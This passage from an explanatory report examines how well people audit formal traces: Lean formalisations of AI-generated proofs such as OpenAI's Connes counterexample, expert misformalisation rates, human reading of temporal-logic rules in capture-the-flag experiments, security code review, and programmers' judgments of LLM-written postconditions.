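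A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and other commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. People also began to question the critique's origin. The institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website, and the text appeared to be machine-generated. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record of a qualified specialist who had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant. Some people had tried to settle the dispute by asking language models which side was right.

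Both sides had Lean files without gaps. If the two sets of files proved contradictory claims about the same groups under the same definitions, Lean's logic would be inconsistent. It is far more likely that at least one set doesn't prove what its authors reported, but the kernel can't identify which one.

Kallel and El Louadi think that an auditor could not resolve this dispute by reading OpenAI's statement alone. They say the disagreement is about whether certain lemmas on the ICC condition apply to the groups the model constructed. They seem to underrate what the kernel had already checked. They report that OpenAI's formal statement includes ICC as an explicit condition and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel accepted a proof that some family of groups meets that condition, then such a family exists, since a misapplied lemma would have made the proof fail. A critic would therefore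 have to find a fault in one of the definitions, an unwanted assumption, or a bug in Lean. The formal trace had narrowed the dispute from 37,000 lines to 223 lines and some mechanical checks, though it was still difficult to get someone qualified to read those 223 lines.

*ICC Property (T) Groups without W\*-Superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) provided another way to check whether the conjecture was true by constructing a separate counterexample. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and both he and OpenAI describe the two projects as independent. Zhou also used AI, and credits GPT-5.6 Sol and other tools with finding most of the construction under his guidance. He then reorganised and checked the argument himself, using Lean for selected parts.

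The two counterexamples use the same general idea. Each group combines a commutative group D with another group H that acts on D by rearranging its elements. A Fourier transform turns the algebra of the combined group into one that depends on how H moves the points of a related space, the dual of D. Points in the dual can also be added, but the algebra doesn't preserve all the information about this addition, so two groups can differ in their addition and still have the same algebra. OpenAI's construction keeps H fixed and changes D, so that one group contains elements of order four (those that first return to the identity after four repetitions) and another contains none. Zhou's construction keeps both D and H and changes how H acts on D.

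Zhou found one pair of groups, which is enough to show that Connes's conjecture is false, so this conclusion no longer depends on OpenAI's files. But one pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's infinite family. The mathematician Sorin Popa had asked whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share the same algebra, and according to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, the infinite family shows that the answer is no. Someone who wants to rely on that answer still needs OpenAI's theorem, and needs its formal statement to be right.

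There may be a third counterexample. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who reported that Anthropic's Fable model had solved five of the ten problems, including this one, within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Agreement between separate arguments is good evidence about the conjecture but weaker evidence about any particular Lean file, since a correct conclusion can accompany a faulty formal statement.

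### What human reviewers found in the ten results

People did read the rest of the August release, with varying thoroughness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of its ten chapters and found that no confirmed substantive error remained in a main result. Only one assessment covered the Connes chapter, and it found the chapter's main construction sound.

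This is encouraging, but the 18 documents should not be counted as independent verifications. Three of the chapters had only one assessment each, and some reviewers checked only particular constants or lemmas, not the whole argument. Sienicki and Sienicki also took part in the project whose reviews they summarised, and they used AI to help organise, write and check their paper.

The reviewers disagreed most about the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One recommended minor revisions, while another wanted major revisions because several steps were too compressed for anyone to check independently. Neither found an error. Steps that can't be checked would normally leave the theorem in doubt, but Lean's kernel had accepted a proof of a formal version. If that version states the same theorem as the manuscript, the theorem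 is true even if the prose argument needs repair. A reader who can't follow the compressed steps but can read Lean can therefore check the formal statement instead.

For the closest vector problem, OpenAI had shown that it is hard to find a grid point within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible distance from the target. Song's later paper supported this result by raising the factor to n^(1/8−ε), for any small positive ε. If getting within the larger factor is hard, getting within the smaller one is too, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this works only if the two papers define the problem and its difficulty in matching ways, which someone still has to check by comparing the definitions.

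An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki contributed, went wrong on a lemma in OpenAI's chapter on quantum parallel repetition because it worked from text that software had extracted from the PDF. The chapter deals with players who play many copies of a game at once. The lemma includes a condition on the average probability of losing one of the remaining copies, given that the players have won certain others. In the manuscript, Wᵢ stands for winning copy i, and Wᵢ with a bar over the W stands for losing it. The software dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about winning.

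The auditors then raised an objection that was plausible for the formula in front of them, to which one could even build a counterexample. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript. This false alarm came about in much the same way as a misformalisation does, with someone reasoning well about a statement that was not the intended one. A Lean file is plain text, so an auditor who reads it directly is less likely to lose a symbol like this. But the auditor still has to compare the file with the manuscript, and could easily be using a damaged copy of the manuscript.

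### How often experts get the statement wrong

Browning and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how often a carefully written formal statement is wrong. Their dataset, AnnalsChallenge, consists of the main results of 50 papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. Over ten months they wrote the statements in Lean by hand, using Mathlib's definitions where they could. The team included mathematicians from a range of fields who had experience with Lean. They reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper.

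They then had Claude Fable 5 audit each file, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked the models to look for subtle errors in the statement or its definitions, and suggested testing special cases or trying to disprove the theorem. The team checked the models' findings by hand.

| Result of the AI audits | Papers (of 50) |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
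| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the team's formalisation | 11 |

So after expert review, the formalisations of 11 of the 50 papers (22%) still contained a mistake. The 50 papers were also relatively easy to formalise. The team had rated all 207 papers in the journal from 1 (easiest) to 5 by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 were rated 1, meaning Mathlib already had every definition they needed. They formalised none of the 74 papers rated 4 or 5. Experts would presumably make more mistakes on harder statements, where they have to write more definitions themselves.

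The true error rate may be higher than 22%, because the experts and the models may both have missed some of the same mistakes. Before releasing the dataset, the team fixed every mistake the audits had found, and by early October 2026 nobody had found another misformalisation in it.

In the seven papers with missing assumptions, the published theorem was false as printed. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a probability, and the bound includes the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the bound is zero, but the probability is positive. The theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. A specialist would probably supply the assumption without noticing it was missing.

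In these cases, an exact copy of the printed theorem would have been false, so the team formalised what they thought the mathematicians had meant, and asked them when it wasn't clear. Papers also sometimes rely on conventions that only people in the field know. For example, "Fourier transform" can mean different things in different papers, and the theorem and the definitions around it don't always make clear which is meant. A formalisation specialist working alone could choose a reasonable definition that the paper's author didn't intend.

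The audits are also a reason not to dismiss OpenAI's "agent-reviewed" files as unchecked, since AI reviewers found mistakes here that a team of experts had missed. But in AnnalsChallenge, people wrote and reviewed the statements before the models checked them, and people then judged what the models found. OpenAI's model wrote the formal statements itself, and the metadata recorded no human review. Other mathematicians now also use AI to check what formal statements say. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on later results from OpenAI, describes how independent AI instances read OpenAI's Lean files to determine exactly what the files formalise.

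Proving a formal statement is also a partial test of whether it states the intended question. By 2 October, people and companies had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements, most of them produced with AI systems. If Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement has no proof, so these proofs rule out mistakes that make a theorem false, but not mistakes that make it too easy to prove, like the faulty definition of prime numbers.

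That test is less useful for open problems, because if nobody can prove a formal statement, the problem may just be hard. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October FormalConjectures, a collection of Lean statements that focuses on open problems, held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but the share of faulty statements could be higher or lower, because one statement may have needed several fixes, one fix may have corrected several statements, and nobody knows how many faults remain.

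## Predicting what a logical rule allows

Unlike a theorem, which makes one claim that an auditor checks against the intended one, a rule for a robot or a business process permits many courses of events. Its auditor has to work out whether any of them would be unacceptable. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time.

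### From symbols to behaviour

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a series of steps. These are its three most common operators:

| Operator | Read aloud | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G x | always x | x holds now and at every later step |
| F x | eventually x | x holds now or at some later step |
| x U y | x until y | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before that |

Suppose a robot is playing capture the flag. It starts at home, and to win it has to reach a flag and come back without an opponent tagging it. A programmer writes this rule, in which ¬ means "not":

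G ¬tagged ∧ F flag ∧ F home

Read aloud, this is "always not tagged, and eventually at the flag, and eventually at home". The translation is accurate, and it sounds like a description of winning. But the robot starts at home, so it satisfies "eventually at home" before it has moved. The rule allows it to walk to the flag and stay there forever. To prevent this, the programmer has to put one "eventually" inside another:

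G ¬tagged ∧ F (flag ∧ F home)

Now the robot must be at the flag at some step, and at home at some step after that.

Translating a formula takes one pass through its symbols. Predicting what it allows is harder because the reader has to consider sequences of events that the formula doesn't list. A robot that can move in four directions or stay put has 5¹⁰ possible sequences of moves in ten steps, or nearly ten million. One losing sequence that obeys the rule is enough to reject it, but approving the rule takes an argument that covers every sequence it allows. A reader who approves the rule after imagining a few winning sequences has shown only that it permits winning.

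### The capture-the-flag experiment

AI systems can learn temporal-logic rules from examples of behaviour, and researchers often recommend such rules on the grounds that people can interpret them. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a large database of scientific papers for work from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". They found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science in support of the claim but did not build those findings into their methods. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the rules. The search would have missed papers that tested readers without using those terms, and a few such papers exist.

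Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then ran their own test with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups that specialise in formal methods. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical quantities and time limits to the operators above. Participants first learned the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

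Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a rule for the blue team's plans. The blue team had to reach a flag and return it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- every plan that obeys the rule wins
- no plan can obey the rule
- some plan obeys the rule and loses

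They also rated their confidence, and earned more money for more correct answers.

The rules appeared in three formats. One was the bare formula. Another replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The last was a decision tree.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the rules were valid, meaning that every plan obeying them won, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

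Some participants must have been much better at the task than others. If everyone had had the same 45% chance on every case, luck would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but the actual figure was 20. People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants rated their own familiarity, and Siu and colleagues lowered the ratings of those whose written explanations showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic.

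Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The English version kept the structure of the formula, so a reader of the faulty flag rule would face the same problem in English. The phrases "eventually at the flag" and "eventually at home" are easy to understand, but the reader still has to notice that the robot starts at home.

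Most participants judged most of the valid rules correctly but most of the rules that allowed a loss incorrectly. Acceptance bias would produce this pattern. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For an auditor, accepting a rule that allows a loss is a worse error than rejecting a valid one.

Participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but the difference was too small to help identify which answers were correct. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An organisation that relied on such reviewers couldn't find the doubtful verdicts by asking them how sure they were.

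### Asking readers to show their work

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tried a remedy from education research. Its 55 participants judged whether each of ten rules guaranteed a win in a similar game, where a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping away from stationary red players.

Two of the three groups had to draw example paths before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the rule and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one path that obeyed the rule and lost, which proves that the rule is unsafe. In one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule. The control group gave its verdicts without having to draw paths.

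The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew paths with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. After Hurley and colleagues excluded the people who gave up, each group had about 15 members or fewer, so a real improvement of five or ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

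The submitted paths partly explain why drawing them didn't help more. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the rule, so many participants had trouble even with single examples. But when a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to draw three legal wins but didn't find the legal loss. The exercise may have encouraged this, because anyone leaning towards "valid" had to look for wins.

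One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could run out of time. This turns the task into a search for failures, which is what an auditor needs to do.

The two experiments seem to show a rise from 45% to 65%, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
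|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Rules judged by each person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from guessing evenly | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that participants either knew the answer or picked one at random. By that estimate, they knew the answer in about 18% of cases in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The second result is still better, even though the rules were longer, but that experiment used a simpler game and left out people who had given up. The 18% is also too high, because people in the first experiment who didn't know the answer could improve their score by favouring "valid".

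The acceptance bias did not reappear in the second experiment, where participants did about equally well on valid and invalid rules. The reason is unclear, but it may be that answering "valid" took more work than answering "invalid" in two of the three groups, since it required three paths instead of one. If so, the bias might depend partly on the effort each verdict takes, which an organisation could change.

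### Readers who had studied the notation

Most participants in these experiments had only just learned the notation. Other studies have tested people with more training, though usually on easier tasks.

The oldest of these concern Z, a language for specifying software. Psychologists already knew that people make systematic errors when they reason about words like "if" and "not" in ordinary language. *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) set out to test whether people make the same errors in formal notation, and *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) reported a series of experiments. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on the shortcuts they used in ordinary language.

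One of the shortcuts is matching bias, where people treat a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. For example, to find violations of the rule "if the valve is open, the alarm sounds", an inspector should check the open valves and the silent alarms. Someone with matching bias will check the sounding alarms instead of the silent ones because the rule mentions them, although a sounding alarm can't break the rule. Vinter's participants were also more inclined to reason informally when a specification referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

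*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports somewhat better results from 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about the meaning of mathematical symbols and 79% of questions about "if" statements. Accuracy on the "if" questions fell from 83% for a single "if" to 66% when one "if" contained another.

The lowest score, 63%, was for operations whose specification did not cover every situation. An invented example is a rule for adding names to a phone book that covers new names but not names already listed. To answer correctly, the student has to notice what is missing from the specification, and knowing every symbol in it doesn't help much.

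The most detailed evidence on LTL is about how people misunderstand it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience spotted it. They surveyed students in three successive years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When they asked people to translate formulas into English, about 23% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers' were wrong.

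Students had particular trouble with the "until" operator, U. About half of one class of 57, and nine of the 11 students in a later round, thought that x U y could be true even if y never happened. In English, "The machine stays locked until a supervisor approves" can be true even if no supervisor ever approves. LTL requires the approval to happen eventually, so a reader who relies on the English meaning will wrongly think that the rule allows a machine to stay locked forever.

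In another question, the rule was that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Several people wrongly answered that the light blinks forever. The rule applies only when the light is on, so a light that never comes on also obeys it. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one sequence that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. Hurley and colleagues' results make it less certain that this would help, though their participants were mostly beginners working with much longer rules.

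In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues compared several groups on three tasks. The easiest was judging whether a given sequence of events obeyed a formula. The other two were describing a formula in English and writing a formula from an English description.

| Group | Wrong when matching | Wrong when describing | Wrong when writing |
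|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students (two classes) | 2% and 3% | 16% and 16% | 21% and 25% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Novices who had only read the textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after one lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the trained groups worked with a version of LTL for finite sequences, so small differences between rows don't mean much. The researchers also had less time than the students, who did the questions as homework. But the difference between trained people and novices is large on every task, so training helps people read these formulas. The errors also increase in the same order in every group.

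Matching is much easier than the capture-the-flag task because the reader checks only one sequence, which someone else has chosen. Trained readers rarely got matching wrong, but that doesn't mean they would find the dangerous sequence themselves. There are signs of acceptance bias even in matching. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the 2022 survey, they found that students had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that obeyed it.

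### Does another language help?

Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, compared temporal logic with two other formal languages for such rules, both of which companies could use to check compliance with regulations. One is a set of property specification patterns, which name common relationships, such as "a precedes b". The other is an event processing language, in which a rule starts as satisfied or violated and changes status when certain events occur.

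The experiment tested writing, not reading. Each of 215 computer science students received a week's notice, a short guide to one of the languages, and then 90 minutes to translate five rules about bank loans, surgery and building work. Three experts graded the answers. For meaning, the average scores were:

| Language | Bachelor's students | Master's students |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | 28% | 31% |
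| Event processing language | 38% | 50% |
| Property specification patterns | 50% | 47% |

Students with at least a year's experience in industry did no better with LTL, at 31%. An auditor might check a formula by writing an independent version and having a solver compare the two, but these scores suggest that a beginner's version would often be wrong.

The paper also contains, apparently by accident, a good example of how hard LTL is for specialists. Czepa and colleagues consider the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", and give this as a correct translation:

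¬activity2 U activity1

Under Czepa and colleagues' definition of "until", the formula requires activity 1 to happen at some point, but the English rule doesn't. If neither activity ever takes place, the formula is false even though nobody has broken the English rule. Greenman and colleagues found this confusion about "until" among students. LTL's weaker version of "until", which Czepa and colleagues define in the same paper, would avoid it.

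Writers who use the pattern "activity 1 precedes activity 2" don't have to make this choice, because its designers have already made it. Patterns seem to help readers as well. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun (2020) ran two experiments, with 216 participants in total, on how well people understand existing rules. Patterns were the easiest to understand, followed by the event language and then LTL.

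This is compatible with Siu and colleagues' finding that the format made no difference, because their English version replaced each symbol with a word, and readers still had to work out how the words combined. A pattern replaces the whole combination with a single familiar relationship, as restricted-English rules and AI-written descriptions of formulas can also try to do. However, a pattern doesn't show whether the relationship is right for the situation, and a rule made of several patterns could still allow something that nobody intended.

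### Games, experts and missing tools

The two STL experiments are quite artificial, but they come closest to the auditor's real job because participants had to consider everything a rule allows. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't check a rule against something as simple as winning a game, they will do worse with vague aims such as "complete the task safely". That is plausible for someone new to both the notation and the subject. However, a nurse checking a rule about surgery would already know many of the ways surgery can go wrong, whereas the players had to work out how to lose an unfamiliar game. But Vinter's results suggest that familiarity with a subject may also lead people to reason from what usually happens instead of from the rule. Neither STL experiment can show which effect is stronger.

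There is little evidence about how well formal specialists do this job. Only 13 people in the first experiment and seven in the second rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and specialists normally check rules with software, not by hand. For a game with clearly defined rules, a program could either find a legal plan that loses or prove that there isn't one. The experiments therefore measure unaided reading, which is probably the worst way to check a rule when someone can state the goal formally.

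When nobody has stated the goal formally, a program can't identify which paths lose, so a person has to look at what the rule allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could choose the examples. In STL, a program can calculate the margin by which a path satisfies a rule, so it could show people the paths that only just satisfy it. The reader would then judge one path at a time, which is closer to the task on which trained readers made few mistakes. This should help when the danger lies near the limits of the rule, such as when a robot passes as close to an opponent as the rule permits. It might not help with the faulty flag rule, because a robot that walks to the flag, keeps well away from every opponent and never goes home satisfies that rule by a wide margin.

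## Finding errors in code and in claims about code

Far more people can read an ordinary program than a formula in temporal logic, so code should be one of the easier formal traces to audit. Programmers have also checked each other's code for decades, which provides evidence from everyday work as well as experiments.

### How programmers read and review code

Some programmers read code from the top down, starting with a description of what the code is for and then looking at the lines to confirm it. Others work from the bottom up, inferring the purpose from the lines and then comparing it with the description. Programmers can also switch between the two as questions come up. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had ten programmers think aloud while each judged five claims about code. Of these 50 readings, 31 were top-down,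 7 were bottom-up, 10 went back and forth, and 2 were unclear. Top-down reading suits an auditor checking whether code does what someone asked for, but an auditor who expects the lines to match the description may miss small differences between them.

In a code review, programmers other than the author examine a change before it becomes part of the main program. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) describes the usual process. The author uploads the changed files with a description, and a review tool shows reviewers the old and new versions side by side. The reviewers comment and the author revises until the reviewers approve the change or the author abandons it. This process is much lighter than the formal inspections of the 1970s, which included a meeting. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) notes that the lighter process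 has also made the results less predictable.

### How many reviewers find a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by planting one and counting how many people report it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code accepted user input without checking it. Each participant saw one of two versions.

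In one version, the program pasted whatever the user typed into a database query. This allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types query language instead of an employee number to change what the database does. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. For example, a request for minus five vacation days might add five days to the user's balance.

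The two flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, but SQL injection is a textbook example. Of the 80 people who could have found it, 52 (65%) did, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity.

Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked quantity. The other 60 missed the flaw both times. Some of them had found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, and mistook it for the vulnerability. An auditor could easily make the same mistake and stop looking after finding one real error.

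In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they know what kind of problem to look for. They gave 150 people code with two planted flaws: an error message contained sensitive data, and the program protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. They asked one group only to review the code. They asked another to look for security problems as well, and gave it a definition of a vulnerability.

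| Planted flaw | Asked to look for security problems? | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Unchecked quantity | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Sensitive data in an error message | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Sensitive data in an error message | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 for passwords | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The instruction made a large difference. Two other groups received the same instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws, but neither group did significantly better than the people who had only the instruction. Several people who missed the MD5 flaw said they hadn't known the algorithm was weak, and asking whether an algorithm is safe doesn't help someone who wrongly believes it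 is.

An audit score also needs a false alarm rate, which these experiments can't measure because every participant reviewed flawed code. The security instruction may have made reviewers better at spotting flaws or just more willing to object. It is also hard to give an equally useful instruction to someone auditing an AI system's program when nobody knows what kind of mistake it might contain.

### What gets past review in real projects

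Unless prompted, code reviewers often focus on things other than security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not at first mention security as a focus of their reviews. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, collected 432,585 review comments from four open-source projects, used keywords to select 20,995, and read those by hand. Only 614 identified a security defect, or about one in 700 of all the comments. This fits with what the developers reported, but it doesn't show what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many the code contained.

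To study which security defects reviewers miss, Paul and colleagues compared two groups of code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. In 516 reviews, someone caught a security defect, and in 374, reviewers approved code that contained one. They assembled the two groups separately, so 374 out of 890 isn't the overall miss rate. The groups contained very different kinds of defect.

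| Kind of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Failure to validate input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that require wider context or running the code. For example, a reviewer can see a dangerous function on a single line, but may have to trace a piece of memory through a large part of the program to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

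Their method probably exaggerates this contrast. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "strcpy", the name of a dangerous function. They took the missed defects from reports of security bugs, where a dangerous function that never caused trouble might not appear. Still, the poor result for input validation agrees with what Braz and her co-workers found for the unchecked quantity.

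Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect if the change affected many directories or, surprisingly, if they had taken part in more reviews. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Experienced reviewers may get the harder changes, or risky changes may attract more reviewers, so these results don't show that experience or a second reviewer is useless.

People may read code differently if they think an AI system wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 software practitioners looked while reviewing four short Python files. Human programmers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

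Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that they were reading no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped. Fourteen participants used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. This seems a good habit for auditors, because the prompt may be the best available record of what somebody wanted.

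### Judging AI-written postconditions

An auditor might read a short claim about a program, such as a postcondition, instead of the whole program. If the postcondition is right, a computer can test the program's output against it on every run, so the person has to judge only a line or two of code. Kaufman and Murali tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, make this judgment.

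The experiment used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants saw a function, its documentation and one postcondition. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour accurately. Each person judged ten postconditions, half of them incorrect.

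A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right output, even if it accepted some wrong ones. Participants separately rated completeness, which meant rejecting every wrong output.

The function `common` shows how hard the task can be. It takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the items that appear in both, in sorted order and without repeats. This was the incorrect postcondition, where `ret` stands for the list that the function returned:

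`ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

It seems to cover everything in the documentation. It sorts the items, takes them from the first list, requires them to be in the second, and has a count that looks as if it removes repeats. But the count is of how often an item appears in `ret`, not in `l1`. Suppose that `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4]. The right output is [1]. To check it, the computer goes through `l1` one item at a time:

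- The first 1 is in `l2` and appears once in `ret`, so it stays.
- The second 1 passes the same two tests, so it stays too.
- The 2 isn't in `l2`, so it goes.

This produces [1, 1], which doesn't equal [1], so the postcondition rejects a correct answer. Trying the two examples in the function's documentation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because neither repeats a number in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong.

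The correct postcondition for the same function was

`all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))`

The postcondition requires every returned item to be in both lists, and the output to be sorted and free of repeats. Ninety-two percent of participants accepted it, which was correct by the experiment's definition. However, it doesn't require the output to include *all* the shared items, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. An auditor relying on this postcondition would also have to notice this omission.

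Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. This gives a false alarm rate of 26.1% and a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.68 for the imaginary careful reader. These programmers could only weakly tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones, and they leaned towards accepting what they were shown.

Kaufman and Murali suggest two possible reasons why participants leaned toward accepting postconditions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI system has written, or showing that a logical statement is wrong may be harder than showing that it is right. The experiment included no postconditions written by people, so it can't measure how much the AI authorship mattered. The response times give some support to the second explanation. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while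 those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

Participants' confidence didn't predict their accuracy, much as in the STL experiments. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not the participant judged it correctly. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that development experience, Python skill, practice writing such conditions or use of language models predicted accuracy. With 86 participants, they could have missed a modest effect, but an organisation still couldn't assume that its senior programmers would do much better.

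### Comments beside the postcondition

The researchers originally set out to test whether plain-language comments help. Some participants saw a postcondition with no comment, and others saw it with one of four kinds of comment. An exact comment meant the same as the postcondition, an over-specified comment added a requirement, an under-specified one left a requirement out, and an incorrect one did both. For the correct postcondition of `common`, the under-specified comment included the requirements that the items be in both lists and sorted, but not that they be unique.

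Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would improve accuracy, but they found no significant improvement, even when the comment was exact. Participants spent longer on the task with an exact comment, perhaps because they were comparing it with the code.

Readers were significantly less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones. They were also less accurate than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Their average confidence was nevertheless higher with under-specified comments (4.25) than with no comment (3.99). Everything in an incomplete comment can be true, so a reader who checks it against the code may find that it all matches and overlook what it leaves out.

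Even when a comment describes a postcondition exactly, the postcondition may be wrong, so the reader still has to compare the comment with what the function should do.

In the think-aloud sessions, where every postcondition had an exact comment, participants often made this comparison by matching the parts of a postcondition one by one against the function or its documentation. This works when a part is plainly missing. For example, one participant noticed that a postcondition for a function about whole numbers never checked that the numbers were whole. Matching is less likely to expose the incorrect condition on `common`, which has a part that appears to deal with repeats but does something else.

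In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged a postcondition to be wrong, they had worked through an example that it failed. Usually they already had a suspicion and used the example to confirm it. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgements. These numbers are small, and people may fall back on intuition because a problem is hard, but the results suggest that an auditor should be wary of approving a condition just because it looks right.

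### What an approval is worth

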